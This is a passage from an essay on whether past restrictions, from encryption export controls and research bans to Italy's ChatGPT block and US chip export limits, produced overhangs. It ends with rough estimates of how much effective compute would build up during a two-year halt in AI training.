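The figures for the provider's network come from *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018). The Chrome figures come from Google (2016) and *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), and the last figure comes from *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026). Measurements based on page loads and on bytes aren't interchangeable. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) shows that even two people who visit the same sites can produce very different percentages, depending on whether they open pages in new tabs. Still, encrypted traffic stayed low for about 13 years after the controls ended and then rose from roughly 10% to more than 90% in about seven, a pattern too large to be explained by differences in measurement.

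Very large companies moved first. YouTube switched to encrypted pages in 2014 and Wikipedia in 2015. On the network studied in *You, the Web and Your Device*, the top 20 domains accounted for about 85% of encrypted data in 2016, and Google and Facebook alone for about 65%. Felt and colleagues trace the change to public attention to surveillance and tampering on the internet, after which companies across the industry began promoting encryption.

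Cheaper computing helped these companies most, because encrypting every page for hundreds of millions of visitors takes a lot of processing. *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017) quotes a statement that Facebook served all its encrypted traffic with software on ordinary machines, without special cryptographic hardware. Murray had listed such hardware as a possible reason for progress in 2001, so the cost of computing had presumably been an obstacle for busy sites.

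Small sites struggled instead with certificates, which usually cost money and took expertise to install and renew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that issues certificates free and automatically, removed most of that burden. It issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). About 60% of all websites now use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority*.

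Let's Encrypt can't explain the whole rise. Chrome users already loaded 30% to 45% of their pages over encrypted connections in 2015, before the service had issued a million certificates, and companies like Google could easily afford to buy certificates. Free certificates probably mattered more for the second half of the rise. In February 2017, half of the leading websites still didn't encrypt by default, and most servers outside that group didn't support encryption at all, according to Felt and colleagues.

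Browsers began to press sites to encrypt around the same time. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox started warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Google had also begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and the White House had told federal agencies to encrypt theirs. These measures overlapped with the spread of free certificates, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed. The warnings and the free certificates also depended on each other, because a warning is of little use to a site owner who can't afford a certificate, and browser companies could hardly have warned people about most of the web when few sites encrypted.

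### The last few per cent

Adoption of web encryption leveled off after 2020, and the obstacles varied among the sites that remained unencrypted. Attack & Defense (2025), a blog on the security of the Firefox browser, found that 7.9% of page loads couldn't be upgraded to an encrypted connection. Most of these, 5.5% of all loads, went to devices on local networks, such as home routers, which can't easily get valid certificates. The other 2.4% went to insecure pages on the public web.

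For many of the public sites, neither cost nor law was a serious problem. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads in Chrome and concluded that many could switch to encryption fairly easily but had not paid attention to it. Google responded by making the problem visible. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked every user for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced.

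### Were the controls the main obstacle?

The controls were probably the main reason that foreign sites used weaker keys than American ones in the late 1990s, though not the only one, as the French laws and the neglect among American sites show. They can't have been the main reason that most of the web went unencrypted. Foreign sites could always use weak encryption and American sites could always use strong encryption, yet few of either used any. Even if all 720,000 certificates Ristic counted had belonged to American sites, and Americans had registered only a third of the domain names, fewer than 2% of American sites would have had a matching certificate, after a decade and a half in which no export rule had restricted them.

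Differences between countries in the use of encrypted pages in 2017 don't match the old export controls either. Felt and colleagues found that Indians used encrypted pages slightly more than Germans did, and that East Asian countries lagged well behind the rest of the world. Local websites and habits seem to explain this better than controls that had ended 17 years earlier.

The best counterargument is that the controls shaped the web while its designers were still making basic choices. If they hadn't had to produce a weak version for most of the world, they might have made encryption the default from the start, and nobody would have had to convert millions of sites later. Google wrote in 2016 that the difficulty of converting sites had held encryption back for several years, so a different start could have saved a lot of time. There is no way to test this with the surveys, because every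 country used the same web. But computing was expensive in the 1990s and certificates cost money, so designers would have had good reason to leave most pages unencrypted even without the controls.

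## Research that was restricted and then freed

Export controls limited who could buy strong encryption, but engineers kept improving it. A restriction on research can stop the improvement itself. Some people expect unusually fast progress when such a restriction ends, because the technology's inputs may have kept improving in the meantime, creating an overhang.

### How an overhang would work

Suppose a machine's performance depends on its design and on one input, such as an engine. The design improves by 20% a year and the input by 30%, so performance grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A government then bans work on the machine for five years, while other industries keep improving the input. Without the ban, performance would have grown 9.2-fold in that time. When the ban ends, builders put the new input into the old design, and performance jumps 3.7-fold. That much progress would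 normally take about three years, so the machine is still two years behind its old trend.

| During the five-year ban | Performance when it ends, compared with the start | Years behind the old trend | Share of the delay recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input improves 30% a year, design 10% | 6.0 times | 1.0 | 80% |
| Input improves 30% a year, design stops | 3.7 times | 2.1 | 59% |
| Input improves 15% a year, design stops | 2.0 times | 3.4 | 31% |
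| Both stop | unchanged | 5.0 | 0% |

An overhang can therefore cause a jump without fully returning the technology to its trend. Designers would also have to make up the work they missed to get it back to trend, which they might do if they had kept designing on paper or if the better input made design easier.

### A search for precedents

The research group AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs from two databases for past cases of overhang, to learn whether a pause in AI development would create one (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, 2023). The Performance Curve Database, at the Santa Fe Institute, has 135 entries, most of which record a product's cost and output over time. The other database holds the group's own 21 case studies of technological progress, most of which chart record performances.

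A graph had to show a clear trend, a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had to cause the pause, and better inputs had to drive the growth afterwards. The group also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

The land speed record, the highest speed anyone has driven on land, is a near match for a case in which progress sped up after a restriction ended. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war production. The next record came in 1947, but speeds hardly rose until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record climbed quickly. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, its rate of increase rose from 1.8 miles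 per hour a year to 164 miles per hour a year in 1964 and 1965.

The land speed record is a poor match in several ways. Speeds never quite returned to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s, and they soon stalled again. The Second World War can't directly explain the 18 years of little progress that followed it. The rules of the sport may have prolonged the pause, because the international motoring federation recognised only cars whose engines drove their wheels. Craig Breedlove's jet car passed 407 miles per hour in August 1963, but the record was unofficial at first, and the governing bodies didn't agree to accept jet cars until December 1964. Few people were trying to break the record. As AI Impacts notes, someone might have built a jet car sooner if the technology had mattered more, and progress would then have been smoother.

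Two other graphs looked more like an overhang. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then grew quickly back to its earlier trend, and the energy of particle accelerators rose in similar bursts. But both pauses came from difficulties within the technology. For instance, moving from the third to the fourth generation of optical cables required three design changes at once, while most other steps required one.

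Readers of the article suggested warships as another precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost ended battleship construction, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States built more than a hundred aircraft carriers during the Second World War. Tonnage figures show something like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. The figures are unreliable, and some are apparently wrong by a factor of ten. The United States needed ships for the war, which explains its expansion better than the end of the treaty does.

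### Alcohol and nuclear power

Prohibition, which outlawed the sale of alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, is one of the few cases in which a government banned an entire industry and then repealed the ban. Manufacturing improved considerably in those years and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so it might have become much cheaper after repeal. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable prices from before and after, so it looked at consumption instead.

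Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate how much Americans drank. Drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It stayed virtually the same just after repeal and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* dates the full recovery later, to the 1960s and 1970s.

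Repeal therefore brought no rush of drinkers, probably because most people who wanted alcohol were already buying it illegally. The Great Depression may also have held sales down. The barrier also fell in stages. Thirty-two states had their own bans before the national one, according to Jason Taylor of Central Michigan University, and some state and local bans outlasted it. However, consumption is a poor test of overhang, because producers can make large technical gains while people drink the same amount.

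Nuclear power has had no comparable repeal. Building a reactor in the United States became steadily cheaper in the 1960s and then much more expensive, an increase AI Impacts attributes to stricter safety rules. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, to about their 1960s level. AI Impacts points out that if the earlier trend had continued until now, reactors would cost about a millionth of what they do, and that even supporters don't expect costs to fall that far.

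This argument is weak because the trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966. The cost of materials alone would have stopped the trend long ago, but some overhang could exist even if the trend would not have lasted 60 years.

Some readers replied that nuclear power is a good example of overhang. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors since the 1960s, but companies have built few of them. The industry also lost workers, mines and factories, or never developed them. If governments loosened the rules, growth would probably be slow while companies built up that capacity, and faster afterwards. Cheap, proven designs would not be enough by themselves, much as legalising GM soy in Brazil did not immediately provide seed for the centre-west.

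### Why overhangs might be rare

AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The groups that won a temporary ban are still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. When a ban does end, new rules often replace it.

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to hold off on experiments of this kind that might create dangerous organisms. The pause was voluntary and covered only certain experiments, though AI Impacts calls it a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. In early 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Some of the guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than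 before the pause. The pause lasted less than a year, so research tools had little time to improve, and the case is weak evidence about overhang either way.

Investors and skilled people may also leave during a ban. Investors back a young technology because they expect it to succeed later, and even a temporary ban makes that less likely. Investors can return quickly, but researchers who have changed fields and students who chose another career are harder to recruit.

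Finally, if the banned technology accounted for a large share of an input's sales, the input's makers have less money and less reason to improve it. In the worked example, halving the input's yearly improvement cut the recovery from 59% to 31%. This didn't matter for record-breaking cars, which used hardly any of the world's jet engines. Readers objected that some inputs, such as computer chips, would keep improving because they have many other uses.

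### How much the search proves

Of the several hundred graphs, only those with an outside pause can show what happens after one. Suppose the search had found five such pauses and no overhang after any of them. Even if overhangs followed 45% of outside pauses, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of that result. With 20 pauses and no overhang, the chance would be the same if overhangs followed 14% of them. AI Impacts doesn't count how many of its graphs include an outside pause. Readers argued that such pauses have been extremely rare, which would explain why the search found so few overhangs.

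Grace (2020) says that much of the case-study data seems at least somewhat unreliable, though she expects the broad outlines to be correct. Errors in the data could easily hide a small overhang. They are less likely to hide a large one, because the purpose of the case studies was to find abrupt jumps in progress. AI Impacts found that such jumps were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause. The search is therefore fairly good evidence that overhangs cause few of the big jumps in technology, but weak evidence about how often a pause leads to an overhang.

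### Genes that a company controlled

Comparisons between restricted and unrestricted research provide better evidence on what happens after a restriction ends. The studies below count papers, patents and products, so they measure how much work people did rather than how good the technology became. They can still show whether researchers came back and whether they made up for lost time.

In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome that included some genes the publicly funded Human Genome Project had not yet sequenced. The public project put its sequences in the public domain. For genes that only Celera had sequenced, companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery, while academic researchers could use the data free for non-commercial work. The restrictions ended gene by gene as the public project sequenced the same genes, and everyone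 knew that it would finish by 2003.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) tracked the 1,682 genes that Celera controlled, about 6% of all known human genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

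Some of this gap could have arisen without restrictions, because the public project had targeted genes with known medical value first. Williams therefore compared the same genes before and after they became free. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. The two groups had been about equally promising, judging by earlier publications. Across the tests, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%.

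The number of papers published on a gene each year rose in the first year it was free and then stayed at about the new level. There was no burst, even though researchers had known when the restrictions would end and could have saved up their work. The genes freed in 2003 soon attracted about as many new papers a year as those freed in 2002, but for years afterwards scientists had linked fewer of them to a trait or disease. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction set research back by exactly one year, with no later catch-up, but a small recovery would also fit the data.

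Williams cites similar work by Fiona Murray and colleagues on genetically engineered mice. After DuPont's restrictions on the mice ended, citations to papers on them rose by 20% to 40% relative to citations to papers on other mice. This looks more like a return to normal than catch-up. If the restrictions had cut research by 20% to 30%, as Celera's did, research would have to rise by 25% to 43% just to return to its earlier level.

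### Wartime secrets

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a larger restriction that ended almost all at once. From July 1940 the US patent office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret and could suspend their patent applications. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights, and the penalties later included prison. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

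Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were kept secret, since one from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured how far each year's secret patents differed from other patents in the same field and year, and then compared those differences across years.

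Among companies not doing government war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those filed in 1940 to earn at least one later citation. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded among later ones. Gross calls this a lost generation of inventions. Follow-up work seems to have returned to its ordinary pace, but there is no sign that inventors made up for what they had missed, because the patents that stayed secret longest did not receive extra citations in later years.

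Once secrecy ended, ideas spread faster than products. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents from 1945, and remained so. Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no clear gap between them and terms from other patents.

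Some companies didn't return to the restricted fields. The larger the share of a company's wartime patent applications in a field that were made secret, the less likely it was to patent in that field after the war. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among small companies and those without government research contracts. This supports AI Impacts' argument that people and money move elsewhere during a ban and don't all come back.

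Patents can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because large companies would have been the quickest to switch to trade secrets, and they reacted least. A 1951 law also let the government keep issuing secrecy orders in peacetime, which could have discouraged companies from going back.

### Stem cells

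Research on human embryonic stem cells had already recovered when the US government ended its funding limits in March 2009. These cells come from early embryos and can develop into any type of tissue. The limits, imposed in August 2001, restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed, but scientists could still use other money to work on newer lines.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured follow-up research by counting the papers that cited 16 important early articles on stem cells. It compared papers by American and foreign scientists, and did the same for 51 early articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates, but the funding limits applied only to stem cells. The table shows how far American stem cell research fell behind foreign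 research, after allowing for the difference between American and foreign research on RNA interference.

| Period | American follow-up research compared with foreign |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | no clear difference |

Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than those by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues think that leading universities found other sources of money and that some researchers worked with partners in countries with looser rules. State governments also began to pay for stem cell research, but little of that money had arrived when the recovery began.

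Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the restrictions had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Scientists in the United States accounted for 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems, because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers on the cells in the first five years. The total therefore mostly reflects the period when American research was already recovering.

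The limits did reduce the work they targeted most directly, the creation of new cell lines, according to a study by Moon and Cho that Vakili and colleagues cite. Stricter national rules seem to have had a larger effect. Ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany, Japan and France, produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of papers on RNA interference. American scientists had more ways around their government's limits. States provided $250 million for the research in 2007 alone, and almost 30% of American papers on these cells had foreign co-authors.

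The recovery was largely complete by 2007, so the end of the limits in 2009 can't have caused it. American scientists had worked around the limits while they were still in place, just as foreign websites got strong encryption despite the export controls. Vakili and colleagues' data stop in 2010, too soon to show whether the return of federal money led to a further rise.

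## AI services and chips after bans and limited release

Italy blocked the chatbot ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, some AI products reached the European Union months after the United States, and the US government barred and then licensed sales of powerful AI chips to China. Each barrier was short or covered only some countries, and companies elsewhere kept improving the technology. These cases therefore test demand for products that already exist, whereas proposals to pause AI would hold back the products themselves.

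### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. In April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). The service returned on 28 April, according to Fortune (2023).

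Italy's block of ChatGPT makes a good natural experiment because it came without warning and was unrelated to how much Italians wanted the service. Programmers also leave a public record of their work on GitHub, a website where they store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. But the fall appeared only in software releases, the finished versions that programmers publish, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

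A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers. Experienced users resolved fewer of the problems that others had reported.

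Unlike those two papers, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the weeks after the block ended. Its data cover 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. The table shows how Italians' activity differed from its earlier level, after allowing for changes in the other two countries.

| Activity on GitHub | During the block | In the four weeks after it |
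|---|---|---|
| Writing code and starting projects | 6.4% lower | no clear change (0.7% lower) |
| Reviewing code, reporting problems and discussing | no clear change (2.8% lower) | 9.6% higher |
| Using a programming language for the first time | 8.4% lower | no clear change (1.3% higher) |

Italian programmers went back to their normal pace but don't seem to have made up the lost work. Catching up within four weeks would have required about 6.4% more output than usual, and the data are consistent with anything from 6% less to 4% more. In Beraja and Wolf's comparison, the missing code is more like missed haircuts, which people mostly don't make up later, than a postponed car purchase.

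The rise in reviews and discussions is not good evidence of pent-up demand either. These activities had hardly fallen during the block, so there was little to make up, and the increase was clear only in the third week after ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues think that ChatGPT freed time that programmers then spent on other people's code. That would not explain why there were more reviews and discussions than before the block, when programmers also had ChatGPT. New projects rose by 9.9%, and people may have put some of these off, but new projects are only about 4% of the activity in the first row.

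Beginners, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, fared worse. Their output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended. This seems to contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky, who found that less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. The difference may come from the length of the periods studied, since a programmer can cope for two days and still fall behind over a month. The two studies also defined beginners differently.

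Both studies probably understate how much regular users lost, because they average over all programmers, including those who had never tried ChatGPT, and because some Italians bypassed the block.

### Getting round the barrier

Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index on the first working day of the block, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper. The increase faded over the next three days. The number of people using a hard-to-block entrance to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 10%. These figures show interest in getting round the block but not how many people succeeded, because people who search for a VPN may not use one and many employers forbid them.

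Some programmers may have switched to another AI tool, such as GitHub Copilot, which completes code as people type and remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages Copilot supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, had not yet launched in the European Union, so Kreitmeir and Raschky appear to be wrong that Italians could still use them.

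Hidden use can last much longer than a month. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and ran it on scientific papers posted before peer review. By August 2023 it found traces of ChatGPT in about 12.6% of papers, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

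Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. But the restrictions may have had some effect, because many scientists in those countries write in English as a second language and so gain more from a tool that improves their writing. Without restrictions, the gap might have been wider. If OpenAI opened its service there, much of the apparent surge in use among scientists would come from people who already used it, like the Brazilian farmers who had planted smuggled soy.

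### What happened to use after the block

None of these studies counted visits to ChatGPT itself. Italians made 30 million visits between December 2022 and February 2023, or about 10 million a month, according to Similarweb figures quoted by Benzinga. In April 2026 they made 94.7 million, according to Semrush's *Top Websites* (2026). The two companies measure traffic differently, so the ninefold increase is only approximate.

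The block clearly did not destroy Italian demand, but a comparison three years later cannot show whether it slowed adoption for a few months. Comparing monthly visits from Italy and France through the rest of 2023 would be a better test. Even in those figures, a four-week delay would be hard to see because use was growing fast everywhere.

### Share prices

Italy's block on ChatGPT may have hurt investors' expectations for longer than it disrupted programmers' work. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) ranked companies by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the block, the shares of the most exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed. The gap did not notably reverse in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

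Losing access to a new chatbot for four weeks does not easily explain a loss of that size. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors lost confidence in these companies' long-run prospects, perhaps because they expected more regulation. This fits AI Impacts' argument that even a temporary ban makes investors more cautious.

The evidence is fairly weak, however. Share prices move for many reasons, which are hard to separate using a single month of data. A simpler comparison of high-exposure and low-exposure industry portfolios within Italy gave a gap of 5.5%, and the Italian market as a whole showed no significant change. The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered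 the same companies. This evidence is more convincing because it compares people who studied the same company at the same time.

### Late launches in the European Union

Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, reached the European Union in July 2023, and Claude followed in May 2024, according to Bonabi and colleagues. Both had launched elsewhere in March 2023, so Europeans waited about four months for Bard and fourteen for Claude.

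There seem to be no public figures comparing how quickly Europeans and Americans took up these products at the same stage. Semrush's Italian ranking for April 2026 gives Gemini 29.0 million visits and Claude 17.1 million, both far behind ChatGPT. The three products rank in the order they arrived in Italy. A late start may have done lasting harm, but the order could be the same in countries that got all three on time. Comparing each product's share of visits in Italy with its share in the United States would help show whether the delay mattered.

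Fast growth after a European launch doesn't prove that people had been waiting. The number of Europeans using ChatGPT's search feature quadrupled in six months, according to TecnoAndroid. Without the growth rate in other regions, we can't tell whether this was unusual or how a popular new feature normally spreads. Some Europeans had probably already used delayed products through VPNs, and their visits would have counted as foreign traffic until the official launch.

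Latecomers have a strong advantage in AI too, because companies replace their models so often. Europeans who first used Claude in May 2024 got a much better model than Americans had started with.

### Nvidia's chips in China

In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and it later tightened the limits. It then relaxed them for Nvidia's Hopper-generation H200 chip. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026 the government began to review export applications individually. The government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

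Almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China for about half a year after the licences arrived, though deliveries should have surged at once if the controls had only postponed purchases. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that more companies had licences but still received very few chips. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Their American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 chips per company (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), so each had received about a tenth of its limit.

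Sales then picked up briefly. In late August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent.

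The Chinese government was the main obstacle by then. It wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports, although Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Buyers had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, and Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

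The estimate of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and doesn't fit easily with Nvidia's sales. In October a mainland university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Even at half that price, $2.4 billion in sales would cover only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in different quarters or not recorded them yet, or the estimate may be too high.

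### Lost demand or blocked demand?

James concluded in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese-made chips had already cornered the market. American encryption also faced foreign substitutes by the time its export controls ended. But website owners abroad could then install the American software, whereas a Chinese company needs its own government's permission to import a chip.

Prices suggest that Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips survived. EconoTimes reports that in late October a seller in mainland China quoted roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. This was an asking price, not a confirmed sale, and demand for AI computing has also grown worldwide. Chinese companies may be buying domestic chips because they can get them, while still preferring Nvidia's.

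In the waiting-list models' terms, there is a queue, but suppliers can serve almost none of it. The low sales so far are therefore weak evidence of a lasting loss of demand. The loss could become permanent if the delay continues, because companies that write their software for Chinese chips will find it more expensive to switch back. A lasting loss for Nvidia would be a smaller loss for Chinese AI, since domestic chips can do part of the same work.

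The licence terms also held back sales. The licences covered a chip that was no longer Nvidia's newest, and Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan through the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them to China. American and Chinese officials could each stop the trade at any time, so buyers had a reason not to rely on it.

### Models for selected users first

AI developers sometimes give a new model to selected customers before releasing it to everyone. If the MIT bitcoin experiment is a good guide, the wait should matter little to most users but could discourage enthusiasts.

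There seem to be no public usage figures for testing this. Total use after the wide release wouldn't be enough, because a new model usually appears in an app people already have, so millions can start using it on the first day without having waited for it or even heard of it. A proper test would compare how long enthusiasts with early access and enthusiasts who had to wait kept using the model.

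## What might follow an AI slowdown

In 2026, politicians and some AI developers proposed slowing the improvement of AI itself, not just its spread to particular countries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of improvement.

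Many critics of a pause fear that an overhang would make AI improve dangerously fast once the limits ended. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman concludes that this would happen only if progress could return to roughly where it would have been without the limits, and either the limits ended suddenly or companies evaded them.

### What would build up under each kind of limit

A limit on release stops a company from offering a finished model to the public. A draft bill from Anthropic, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. While a release is blocked, the company develops better models and unmet demand grows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost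 of running a model at a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, so users would also gain some advantage from starting late.

Late approval of medicines is the closest match to a limit on releasing AI models, because in both cases a finished product waits for permission. But unlike a drug company with an unapproved drug, an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so the limit would hold back customers more than developers. If it applied everywhere, nobody outside the company would have used the model, and there might be as few people waiting for it as there were for mobile phones in the United States before 1983. Most people would already have an older model in the same app, though, so those who wanted the new one could switch within a day of its release.

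A limit on large training runs would stop or cap the computations that produce new models, but chips, algorithms and money could still accumulate. Something similar happened with the land speed record, where military demand kept improving jet engines while nobody was putting them in cars. AI chips also have other buyers, since companies need them to run existing models. But unlike the builders of record-breaking cars, AI developers buy a large share of their main input and employ many of the people who improve the algorithms, so a limit could also slow progress in chips and algorithms. The studies of restricted genes and secret patents are a better guide to the effect on researchers. They found that research returned to its normal pace without a burst, but they didn't measure how well the technology performed.

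Under a limit on chips or data centres, algorithms and savings can still accumulate, but computing capacity cannot. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. The wartime ban on new television stations is a fair comparison because factories took time to restart. Nuclear power is another because it lost suppliers and workers. But chip makers could still sell abroad during an American moratorium, so their industry wouldn't shrink as the nuclear industry did, and other countries could use the chips.

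### A two-year halt in training

A rough calculation shows how large the jump after a halt in training might be. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of calculations it performs. Better software, meaning better algorithms and training data, lets a company reach the same capability with less compute. Multiplying the compute by the gain from software gives "effective compute", which grows each year by

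gain in chip value × gain in software × growth in spending.

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, and that the cost of training leading models is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly.

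The rate for software is much less certain. Older estimates put it at a factor of about 3 a year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. If it is 10, effective compute grows by a factor of about 52 a year.

Suppose all large training stops for two years. The table shows, for four rates of software progress, how much more effective compute the first model after the halt could use than the last model before it.

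| What keeps growing during the halt | Software 2× a year | Software 3× a year | Software 10× a year | Software 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip value only | 2.2× | 2.2× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Chip value and software | 9× | 20× | 220× | 5,600× |
| Chip value, software and spending | 110× | 240× | 2,700× | 68,000× |

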